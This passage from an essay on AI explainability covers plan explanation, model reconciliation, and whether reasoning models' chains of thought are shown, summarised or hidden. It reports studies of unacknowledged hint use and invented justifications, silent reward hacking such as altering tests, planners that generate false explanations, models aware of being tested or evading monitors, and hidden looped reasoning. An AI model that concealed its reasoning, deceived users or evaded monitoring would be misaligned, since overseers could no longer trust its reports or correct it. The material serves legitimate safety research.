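Full explanations can become long. In a version of the coffee example from Winikoff, the agent fetches its own staff card and gets coffee from the kitchen. When asked why it got its own card, the agent gives six reasons, including that Ann was out and that it preferred the kitchen to the shop. Someone who had expected it to borrow a colleague's card needs only two of these: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use that one.

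Winikoff therefore uses the question "why did you do this instead of that?" to filter the reasons in an explanation. The program finds the point in the tree where the paths to the two actions split and drops the goals and conditions they share above it. It also drops the requirements of earlier actions, on the assumption that the user would have asked about those if they had been surprising. In tests on 1,000 random trees, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once full explanations exceeded about ten reasons.

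A survey then presented people with three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. Participants saw a full explanation, a contrastive one or none, and Winikoff analysed 104 responses. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust for the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, it was 3.67 and 3.17 respectively.

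When participants compared the two kinds side by side, they favoured the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, and showed no clear preference in the remaining pair. One of the contrastive explanations that did badly was for why the robot had turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. The filter had removed the fact that the pancake was ready to turn, which was probably what people wanted to know if they had never thought of tossing it. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative they have in mind.

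Surprisingly, the group that received no explanation had higher median trust than the group that received full explanations, though this could be chance. In two of the six situations, people who had read a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or too complex.

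The gain in trust is hard to interpret. Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, so more trust counts as a better result. An explanation that made people trust a faulty robot would have scored just as well. Only a study in which the robot sometimes makes mistakes could show whether contrastive explanations help people calibrate their trust.

*Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026) presents a method for answering "why this rather than that?" for agents written in AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language. The method reconstructs the decision from a trace of what happened and the triggers and conditions in the agent's plans.

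### When the user pictures the world differently

A user may follow every step of such an explanation and still think the agent acted foolishly, because her beliefs about the world differ from the agent's model of it. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call an explanation that ignores this difference a "soliloquy". Their agents are planners, which compute a sequence of actions from a model instead of relying on plans written in advance. The model contains the starting situation, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and cost of each action. The user also has a model, which consists of her beliefs about the same things.

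A plan is optimal in a model if no other plan reaches the goal at a lower total cost. Let *R* be the robot's model, *H* the user's model, and π a plan that is optimal in *R*. A correction changes a single item in *H* to agree with *R*. Model reconciliation, in its shortest form, means finding the smallest set of corrections *E* for which

C(π, *H* + *E*) = C\*(*H* + *E*)

Here C is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model, and C\* is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. Once the two are equal, the user has no reason to think the robot should have acted differently. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives essentially the same definition.

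Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. The user doesn't know this and thinks that tucking the arm and lowering the torso are separate, optional movements. To carry a block to another place, Fetch plans to pick it up, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. If every action counts as one unit, the models compare as follows.

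| What the user believes | Cheapest plan in her model | Its cost | Cost of Fetch's plan in her model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch can move at any time | Pick up, move, put down | 3 | 4 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | 4 |
| Moving also requires a lowered torso | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | 5 | Plan fails |
| Tucking the arm lowers the torso too | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | 4 |

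At first, tucking looks to the user like a wasted step. The smallest explanation tells her only that Fetch must tuck its arm to move, which is enough to make its plan look as good as any other. She still doesn't know that the torso must be low, or that tucking lowers it. If she later learns only the first of these, Fetch's plan will look wrong again.

The researchers therefore define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever else the user learns about the robot's model. For Fetch, it includes two corrections: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso. For someone who will live with a robot for years, this explanation is more suitable than the one-line version.

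A robot can also avoid having to explain itself by doing what the user expects. This is sensible when the expected plan is only slightly less efficient than the robot's own, but it can be unsafe. For example, a user might expect a Fetch robot to move with its arm out, which might make it fall over.

### The cost of knowing what the user believes

BDI explanations require a well-annotated agent, and model reconciliation also requires a model of the user, which is much harder to obtain. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already has this model, written in the same formal language as its own, and that the user can find the optimal plan as well as a computer can. A household robot would have to infer what its user believes from what she says and does, update its model whenever it or someone else explained something to her, and guess what she had since forgotten. That model would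 be another sensitive record to protect.

Later researchers relaxed these assumptions. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes methods that work with several possible models of the user, or that estimate her model from the alternative she asks about. Other methods use no explicit model and instead learn to predict which information will make an action understandable to her.

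The search takes a lot of computation. Ten differences between two models give 1,024 possible sets of corrections, and the program may have to solve a planning problem from scratch to test each one. In the 2017 experiments on a block-stacking task, finding the smallest explanation took 2 to 19 seconds when the models differed in three places. With ten differences, it took 48 seconds for the easiest problem and almost two hours for the hardest. A rougher test of optimality saved hardly any time in two of the three kinds of task.

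How much reading this saves the user depends on the task. With ten differences, the smallest explanations for block-stacking and for a planetary rover contained one to three corrections. In a delivery task with five differences, they contained four or five, so they were little or no shorter than a full list. Some of the computation may be avoidable, since the 2020 survey reports a newer method that considers explanations during planning and is computationally no harder than ordinary planning.

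Designers can also do without a model of what the user believes. *Visualizations for an Explainable Planning Agent* (Chakraborti, Fadnis and colleagues, 2017) describes a display for Mr. Jones, an assistant in an instrumented meeting room at IBM. The display shows the conditions and effects of each action in a plan and greys out those the plan doesn't need to be optimal (11 of 30 in one example). *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) proposes letting the user add a constraint by asking a question, which requires her to think of the right one. If she asks why the robot didn't go through the kitchen first, the planner can work out the best plan that starts with the kitchen, and she can compare it with the original.

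In a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people naturally explain plans by correcting each other's models. Participants played a search-and-rescue robot and marked corrections on a teammate's outdated map to show that their route was the best. The 12 people given no further instructions mostly marked every difference. Another ten, asked to give as little information as possible, mostly found the smallest sufficient set. Many people also wrote comments in the margins, and they were less sure that map corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary. According to the 2020 survey, people who received such corrections could use them to judge whether a plan was optimal.

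### Explanations chosen to mislead

Model reconciliation searches for whatever will make the user accept the plan, and a falsehood may do that as well as the truth. Suppose the medicine robot stays on its dock at two o'clock because its battery is low. If the woman learns this, she will understand why it hasn't moved and can fetch the tablet herself. She would find its behavior just as reasonable if it falsely told her that her doctor had stopped the drug, but then she would miss a dose.

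The original method excludes the second explanation because every correction has to agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a planner without this restriction could deceive people. They mention "significant ethical concerns" but also describe white lies as a source of exciting research problems. Two years later, according to the 2020 survey, Chakraborti and Kambhampati showed how to remove the restriction and generate false explanations. The survey adds that the methods without an explicit model of the user may also drift towards explanations that people find satisfying, whether or not they are true. In a commercial product, this seems a more likely danger than deliberate deception, because it could happen without anyone deciding to lie.

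The restriction is a good rule, and an inspector could enforce it by comparing each explanation with the robot's log. But it guarantees only that the robot's explanations match its model, so after the peppermint, a robot that obeyed it would still tell the woman that she had taken her tablet.

Defenders of short explanations can also argue that omitting facts is not lying. Doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues, and schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's, as Chakraborti and colleagues note. This argument is persuasive as long as the omitted facts don't affect what the person is about to do. A user told only that Fetch must tuck its arm won't expect its torso to come down too, and she could be hurt if her hand is underneath.

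Designers can also slant the selection. The search lets them penalize some corrections more than others, so that the program avoids those corrections where it can. The penalties are meant to reflect how important each correction is, but a manufacturer could heavily penalize any correction that mentions a fault in its product, and every explanation would still be true. To catch this, someone outside the company would need to see the penalties as well as the explanations.

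White lies are harder to rule out when they are kind. A carer might want a robot to give a frightened patient a soothing but false reason for a delay. Under Sorell and Draper's narrow view, this would be wrong only if the deceiver gained from it. The Sharkeys' test, which is based on effects, is safer here because a soothing lie about medicine can change whether a patient takes it, and the patient can't tell which of the robot's reasons are false.

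## Reasoning text in language models: shown, summarised or withheld

A BDI agent can explain its choices because a designer has written down its goals, conditions and preferences in a tree. An agent that runs on a large language model has no such tree, and its decisions come from a neural network that even its developers cannot read. But most of these agents write before they act, sometimes for several pages, in the user's own language, and the text appears to give reasons.

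### How a model comes to write its reasons

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before answering. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program grades the results, and the training makes the text that preceded good scores more likely. Written steps help because the model can use them when it computes later tokens, so it learns to plan, check its arithmetic and revisit mistakes in writing. Engineers call this text a chain of thought. A marker separates it from the answer, so a company can display both or only the answer.

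If such a model ran the medicine robot, it might write at two o'clock that a dose is due but the log shows one taken at 1.31. It might add that the entry came from the camera, whose entries are sometimes wrong, and that the robot will stay on the dock because its instructions forbid a second tablet. This would give the woman a very good explanation. To produce something similar, MYCIN's programmers had to write English templates, and R5's had to add callbacks to the planner. With a language model, the recording and translation seem to be done already, and the developer only has to put the text on a screen.

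The grading program used in training normally scores only the answer, so training rewards reasoning text that leads to good answers, whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached them. The text can contain things that developers have trained the model to keep out of its answers, such as a plan to cheat, which makes it valuable to safety researchers. It can also omit anything the model did not need to write down, since the reader sees only the tokens and not the billions of calculations that produce each one.

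### What each company lets users read

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and withheld the raw reasoning text. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes the company's explanation that it did not want to make "an unaligned chain of thought directly visible to users". OpenAI had also weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the text. ChatGPT users got a summary. Developers who built products on o1 got no summary, though they paid for its reasoning tokens. Willison, one of those developers, was unhappy with the decision because he wants to be able to interpret what a model does with his instructions.

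DeepSeek, a Chinese company, took the opposite course with its R1 model in January 2025 and showed users the full reasoning text. DeepSeek could not have kept the text secret for long, because R1 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Some users liked being able to see when R1 had misunderstood their instructions. OpenAI then began to show more of the reasoning of its o3-mini model, whose earlier summaries had sometimes been wrong, but still did not release the raw text.

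When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it let people read all of the model's reasoning, which it described as "often fascinating and convoluted". Later Claude models return a summary. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna (2026) reports that he searched the session files of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for the reasoning and found a 600-character "signature" but no text. According to the documentation he cites, the signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form, only Anthropic has the key, and customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full text. A keyboard shortcut displays what is called extended thinking, but this is also a summary.

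By then users were also seeing less of the summary. *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (Shopifreaks, 2026) summarises a May 2026 Bloomberg report from workshops in London, where developers complained that the latest versions of Claude Code no longer displayed text about the agent's reasoning as it worked. Some felt pushed out of programming as the tool produced code for hours or days, and they wondered who would be accountable for it. Cat Wu, the head of product for Claude Code, told Bloomberg that the system was "incredibly secure" and that the company had communicated too little about existing controls. Her reply addresses only part of the complaint, since users can still have no idea what a secure agent is doing. The report is consistent with McCanna's account if the summary is now hidden until someone asks for it.

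Google made a similar change to Gemini. *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a post on the company's developer forum, complains that Google replaced the detailed reasoning in AI Studio, its tool for developers, with a much poorer summary and did not document the change. The raw text now reaches developers only as an encrypted "thought signature", which they cannot read. According to Google Cloud's documentation for the Gemini 3 models, a developer's program has to send the signature back with its next request, even at the lowest thinking level, or it gets an error.

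*What Is Reasoning*, an essay from August 2026, observes that companies usually hide the reasoning text of closed models, which they run on their own computers, while open-weight models reveal theirs. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's closed model GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, while the company's open-weight gpt-oss-20b shows its reasoning in full.

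| Models | First display | Display by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, closed | Summary | Summary |
| OpenAI, open-weight (gpt-oss-20b) | Full text | Full text |
| DeepSeek R1 | Full text | Full text |
| Anthropic's Claude | Full text | Summary, less prominent in Claude Code; full text under an enterprise agreement |
| Google's Gemini | Full text in AI Studio | Summary |

None of these displays can show reasoning that a model carries out without writing it down.

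### The reasons for withholding, and the user's claim

OpenAI probably used "competitive advantage" to mean protection from copying, which is how Willison reads it. A rival can train its own model on another model's reasoning text and so gain skills that the first company spent a great deal to develop. One text about a skipped tablet would be worth almost nothing to a rival, but a company cannot easily show such texts to every honest customer without also showing them to a rival with thousands of accounts. That is a fair reason to restrict bulk access, but the restriction does not help the user, and Anthropic's enterprise agreements suggest that a contract can reduce some of the risk.

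Unsafe content is a narrower concern. If someone asks a model how to make a poison, the model may write out part of the method before refusing. OpenAI wanted o1 to reason about its rules without showing users steps that break them. A company could address this by filtering out the dangerous passages, and the concern doesn't justify hiding harmless reasoning, such as why a robot stayed on its dock.

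The concern about safety checks deserves more weight, because those checks protect users too. Companies run automatic monitors that read the reasoning text for signs of misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had the older model GPT-4o read what o3-mini wrote during programming tasks to detect reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a good score without doing the task properly. Reading the text could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and answers, but it works only if the model writes freely. Once customers can see the text, a company has a motive to make it polite, confident and free of embarrassing remarks. Training the model to write that way may remove the signs of misbehaviour that monitors look for.

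That argument is only a reason not to shape the reasoning text through training, and it doesn't settle whether to show the text. A company could publish the raw text with a warning and refuse to act on complaints about its tone, although that would take some self-restraint. Hiding the text also doesn't guarantee that training won't affect it, as several accidents at Anthropic show.

Users' claim to see the reasoning text rests on the arguments for autonomy and accountability. McCanna warns developers not to promise anyone an audit trail of Claude Code's reasoning, because they can log inputs, outputs and the agent's actions, but not the reasoning text that came before each action. He also finds the documentation indirect enough that a hurried reader could mistake the summary for the original reasoning.

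A summary of the model's reasoning is probably enough for everyday use if it is accurate and the company labels it as a summary. The case for releasing the full text is much stronger when an agent has caused serious harm or its user disputes what happened, because the company that wrote the summary may be at fault. But the full text would settle such a dispute only if it showed what actually caused the agent's actions.

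### Hints that models used and did not mention

In April 2025 Anthropic published a test of this, adapting a method that Turpin and colleagues used in 2023. The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question, first without a hint and then with one. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. In another, they told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, gave it the answer and left it to decide whether to use the information. Some hints pointed to the right answer and others to a wrong one. After checking that the model had used the hint, the researchers looked for any mention of it in the reasoning text. They compare this to slipping a student a note before an exam and seeing whether she acknowledges it in her answer.

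Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. For the group of prompts that included the unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The texts that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Both models' reasoning also tended to be less faithful on harder questions.

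A user would have trouble noticing such an omission. Suppose a stray line in the daughter's calendar led the medicine robot's model to skip a round. The model might then write a page of sensible remarks about the spacing of doses and never mention the calendar. Even if every remark were correct, the woman would look for the mistake in the wrong place.

Anthropic trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its reasoning text would put more of its real reasons there. The rate at which Claude mentioned hints rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% and 20% despite further training.

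In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose them in more than 99% of cases. In most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and they often made up a justification instead. In Anthropic's example, a model is asked a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer and given a hint that the answer is fish. It argues at length for fish and abruptly switches to that answer without mentioning the hint.

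Anthropic acknowledges that these quizzes were artificial, and they were easy enough that the models could answer without writing anything down. On a harder task, a model may have to write out its real reasoning to finish. Anthropic has since reported that its newer models no longer follow such hints, which leaves little to measure, although outside researchers have found that hint tests still mostly work. The 25% therefore describes one model in one kind of test, not the share of Claude's reasoning that is true.

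METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* objects to the standard that reasoning text should accurately record every step. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, considers this a very high bar and thinks most safety analyses may not need such a record. It prefers to treat the text as a scratchpad for remembering and planning, and to study how the model uses it. This approach suits a monitor looking for a plan to sabotage a project, because sabotage would take some planning. It is less reassuring for a user, because a model can act on a simple cause, such as a stray calendar entry, without writing any notes.

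*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), a more recent paper, supports the scratchpad view. In an experiment on three leading reasoning models with 45,000 samples, researchers inserted short passages into a model's reasoning, which the model then processed as if it had written them itself. Hints in these passages reliably changed the answers, so the reasoning text affects what a model does and isn't just an explanation composed afterwards. But the models systematically failed to acknowledge this influence when the researchers asked them directly.

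A "why did you do that?" button on a BDI agent searches a log, but on a language model it may only prompt the model to write more text, which is weaker evidence of why it acted than the reasoning it wrote before the action. A company that withholds that reasoning and offers to answer questions instead is therefore giving users the weaker evidence.

### What happens when training reaches the text

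A training run at Google accidentally produced the problem that OpenAI had worried about in 2024. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's reasoning text as well as its solutions. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

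A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The run was small and did not feed into any product. The 61% refers to how often terms associated with reward hacking appeared in the text. Over the same period, the features of solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

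A rough calculation shows how misleading the text had become. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start (11 silent and 89 open) became 126 by the end (about 46 silent and 80 open). Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only a tenth. A developer judging by the wording alone would have thought the problem more than half solved.

Suppose a model has to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. It could repair the program, or it could alter the tests instead. If the grading penalises any text that mentions altering the tests, the model can avoid the penalty by doing the repair or by altering the tests without mentioning it. When the repair is difficult, the second approach succeeds more often, so the training reinforces it. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model wishing to deceive. Dragan and Popa give this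 result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues had warned of the same effect in 2025.

Pressure on the text can also be indirect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments that trained open-source models with a common penalty for drifting too far from their earlier behaviour. With the penalty, a model learned to cheat while writing as though it were solving the problem honestly. This is probably because the earlier model would hardly ever have written about cheating, so writing about honest work stayed closer to its earlier behaviour.

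Anthropic has also accidentally exposed its models' reasoning text to the reward program several times. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error did this in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had exposed a much smaller number of episodes for Opus 4.6, and the text of Opus 4 had been exposed earlier, apparently because the company's priorities were unclear. Exposing the text is less serious than deliberately penalising it, and nobody knows how much these incidents changed what the models write, but they make the text less trustworthy as evidence.

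Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thinks another cause may matter more. Because Claude does not distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its answers, training it to write presentable answers may also affect its reasoning. The group praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its reasoning text free of such pressure.

It also estimates how much work prevention would have taken. Reading 100 random samples of what the reward program received would probably have revealed the larger error within a few hours. A process to catch such faults fairly reliably before training might have taken one person a couple of weeks. One suggested check, which requires no reading, is to alter only the reasoning text and see whether the score changes. This is a trivial amount of work for companies of this size, but it has to continue for as long as anyone trains the model, because many teams build training tasks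 and any of them can make the mistake.

How easily training can reshape a model's reasoning text may depend partly on how much control the model has over it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* finds the lack of control reassuring, since a model that cannot write its reasoning as instructed will have trouble disguising it. This reassurance doesn't apply to every model. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a test of this ability, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist.

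None of these experiments trained a model on the reactions of ordinary users, but the same mechanism would apply if a company rewarded a model for high customer ratings of its reasoning. People might well give lower ratings to reasoning that includes hesitation or admitted guesses, and a model could raise its ratings by leaving out the doubts without becoming any more certain. The woman in the flat would then no longer see the remark that camera entries are sometimes wrong.

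Summaries let a company polish the style of what users read without changing the model's original reasoning, because a separate program can write them. But a summariser trained to please readers can also leave out doubts expressed in that reasoning, and only someone with access to the original can detect the omission.

### Whether the text helps the people who read it

Even faithful reasoning text is useless to someone who cannot follow it. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people read passages with a model's answer and its reasoning, and rated how well they could follow each step. They found R1's raw text the hardest to understand and the most tiring, and found summaries easier. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who had to find errors in reasoning text said it was too long, repetitive and badly organised. They lost track when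 the model corrected itself or jumped ahead. Some checked steps with a web search, and one wanted a tool that would flag possible errors.

These complaints stem from how the model produces the text. A false start is useful to the model and part of an honest record, but a reader who stops halfway may mistake it for the conclusion.

Fernandes and colleagues tested whether seeing the reasoning text helped people solve problems. They gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in the American law school entrance test, with an AI assistant available for each one. One group saw only the assistant's answer. Another saw a summary of its reasoning and the answer. A third saw the full reasoning text and had to press a button to get the answer, a step the researchers added so that people would think for themselves first. All participants rated their confidence after each problem.

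People who saw summaries scored about the same as people who saw only answers, although they trusted the assistant more and found it more pleasant to use. People who saw the full text scored lower than those who saw only answers. All three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done, and the full-text group did so most. The researchers had wrongly predicted that either kind of text would raise scores and that summaries would help people judge their own performance.

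The comparison with the full-text group is less firm than the one between the other two groups. The summary and answer-only groups both used GPT-5, so the summary itself is the likely reason for the extra trust. The full-text group used gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 does not reveal its full reasoning. The researchers chose problems on which the two models performed equally well, so better answers do not explain the full-text group's lower scores. Those scores could come from the length of the text, the clarity or style of gpt-oss-20b's writing, or the extra step of using the button.

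The models got only five of the ten problems right, so anyone who could tell sound reasoning from unsound would have done better than a person who saw only the answers. People evidently could not do this from a summary, yet the summary made them trust the assistant more. Further analysis linked overestimation more to how pleasant people found the assistant than to how much they trusted it. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that smooth, readable text makes people feel they have understood the problem themselves.

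Unlike someone solving a logic puzzle, a user watching an agent often knows something the agent doesn't, such as which folder holds the right files, and may need only one line of the text to see that it has gone wrong. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one stopped it after seeing that it was looking in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the text too dense to follow, and even close attention did not reliably help. A participant without a technical background could not evaluate what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it."

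Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, an assistant that reads the agent's reasoning and its work so far and picks out decisions the agent made without being told to. Sixteen people tried it while an agent built a web application or generated a video. Sidecar helped them notice choices they had not specified and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. A second language model can misread the first, and the study did not test whether Sidecar's account of the agent's decisions was accurate.

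Fernandes and colleagues recommend that an interface ask people for their own reasoning before showing them the model's reasoning or answer. Their button did only half of this, because people reached it after reading the model's text. On the afternoon of the skipped round, the robot could first ask the woman what she put in her mouth at half past one. She would probably remember the peppermint and could say so before the robot told her that she had taken her tablet.

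## Reasoning that is never written down: OpenAI's Astra

A company can show, summarise or withhold a model's reasoning text only if the model writes some. At the start of September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model would reveal less of its thinking because of a technique called recurrent depth. The report alarmed many AI safety researchers, and OpenAI disputed it.

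### How a network can reason in loops

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the numbers, and the last layer's output determines the next token. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through the layers, which is why writing out its steps helps.

A network with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, runs its internal numbers through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026. This model sends the output of its last layer back to the first for a second pass, so every token goes through 44 layers of processing even though the model stores only 22. Other designs make four passes, or let the network stop early on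 easy tokens.

Raschka illustrates written reasoning with the puzzle of finding two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The right-hand column below shows how a looped network might solve it without writing down its steps.

| Stage | Reasoning in text | Reasoning in loops |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Writes "5 and 5 add up to 10" | Turns the question into internal numbers |
| Check | Reads this back and writes "but their product is 25" | Passes those numbers through the same layers again |
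| Second attempt | Writes "3 and 7 add up to 10, and their product is 21" | Makes another pass, if the design allows |
| Answer | 3 and 7 | 3 and 7 |
| Left to read | The mistake, the correction and the answer | The answer |

The looped network might never consider 5 and 5, and its internal numbers may not correspond to separate attempts. A large conventional model could probably also solve a puzzle this easy without notes. Looped models can still write reasoning text, because the loops only add computation before each token, but they need to write less of it.

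Suppose a looped model ran the medicine robot. It might weigh the camera's entry against the rule forbidding a second tablet before producing any words, and then write only "stay on the dock". The woman could still read that decision and the robot's log of camera readings and actions. But she couldn't tell from either one whether the model had taken into account that the camera is sometimes wrong.

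Looping appeals to developers because it improves the performance of a model of a given size. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that it can also reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when businesses are complaining about the cost of the best models. Raschka is more cautious about the savings, explaining that running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once, and mainly saves the memory that the extra layers would occupy. But he also describes a recent study that estimated looped models need 7% to 18% less computation in training to reach the same quality.

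Looping helps most with the kind of work that models would otherwise write out. Raschka describes a research model that could run up to 64 loops. Its score on a test of common sense levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores on school mathematics and programming kept improving. In another study, looping hardly changed how much information a model could memorise but made it better at multi-step mathematics problems.

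### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

The Information's report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, released in 2023, could not do much in one step. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, infers from this that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning.

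Pachocki did not say whether Astra uses loops. Raschka considers it highly likely, but points out that a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers would also fit the statement. Kahn reports that several OpenAI researchers criticised the article for causing undue alarm and said that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which comes close to an admission that Astra uses loops. But Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputes the report and says that Astra's thinking has not moved into a hidden layer. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI objects to the claim about legibility and not to the claim about loops.

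OpenAI has therefore confirmed a limit on depth, but not the technique, the number of loops or the reason for using them. The claim that the loops are meant for efficiency comes from press reports. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture, but his essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published three days after the release, gives no reason for a looped design.

### Less to read, whatever the cause

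OpenAI confirms that Astra's reasoning text has become less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads Astra's reasoning text and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed its answer. The second model did worse with Astra's text than with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. Much of the gap closed when the two models' texts were equally long.

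In a test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning text gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. The final answers were more open about the influence than the reasoning was. They also acknowledged it more often than Sol's answers did, which OpenAI counts as a clear improvement. This may matter more to a user than the omission in the reasoning, since the answer is the part she is sure to see.

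Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. The institute warned that its estimate for mathematics may be too high, because some of the test problems might have been in Astra's training data.

In one sense users have lost little, because OpenAI never showed them the raw text. Pachocki writes that the company hid it mainly to protect it from pressure in training, and only secondarily to stop rivals from copying it. On that reasoning, users went without the text so that it would stay honest enough for OpenAI to monitor for their protection. That protection weakens as the text becomes less informative, and even a perfect summary can't give users information that the text doesn't contain.

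OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model better behaved than Sol. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past programming tasks from its staff, with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting someone's cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that the company now monitors all public use of Astra that involves tools, at considerable expense, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitoring when testers instruct it to.

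The comparison of flags is encouraging, but it depends partly on the reasoning text. Astra's text showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. When OpenAI excluded the cases where either model had written down such a suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this filter misses any suspicion that Astra did not write down, which is a bigger worry with a model that writes less.

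### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI says it is quite confident that Astra's greater control over its reasoning text is not due to architecture, and fairly confident that it is not due to significant direct grading of the text. Pachocki gives three reasons why monitoring is getting harder. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other programs, and training has to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they have become much more capable when they write no reasoning down.

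The LessWrong essay *Astra is hard to monitor* questions whether growing ability fully explains the decline. It argues that the decline is steeper than earlier trends would predict. It also notes that OpenAI reported in March that reinforcement learning reduces a model's control over its text, but Astra's control increased during such training. The essay suggests that some other change contributed, perhaps including the loops. It adds that everyone should hope OpenAI's explanation is wrong, because a company can reverse a design choice, but nobody has an easy remedy if reasoning text becomes less useful as models improve.

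Most of the critics are more worried about later models than about Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called the news potentially "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", mainly because developers could keep adding loops until a model reasons almost entirely in numbers, an unreadable form of reasoning that researchers call "neuralese". Several experts Kahn spoke to feared that OpenAI's example would make the technique normal and that competitors would take it further.

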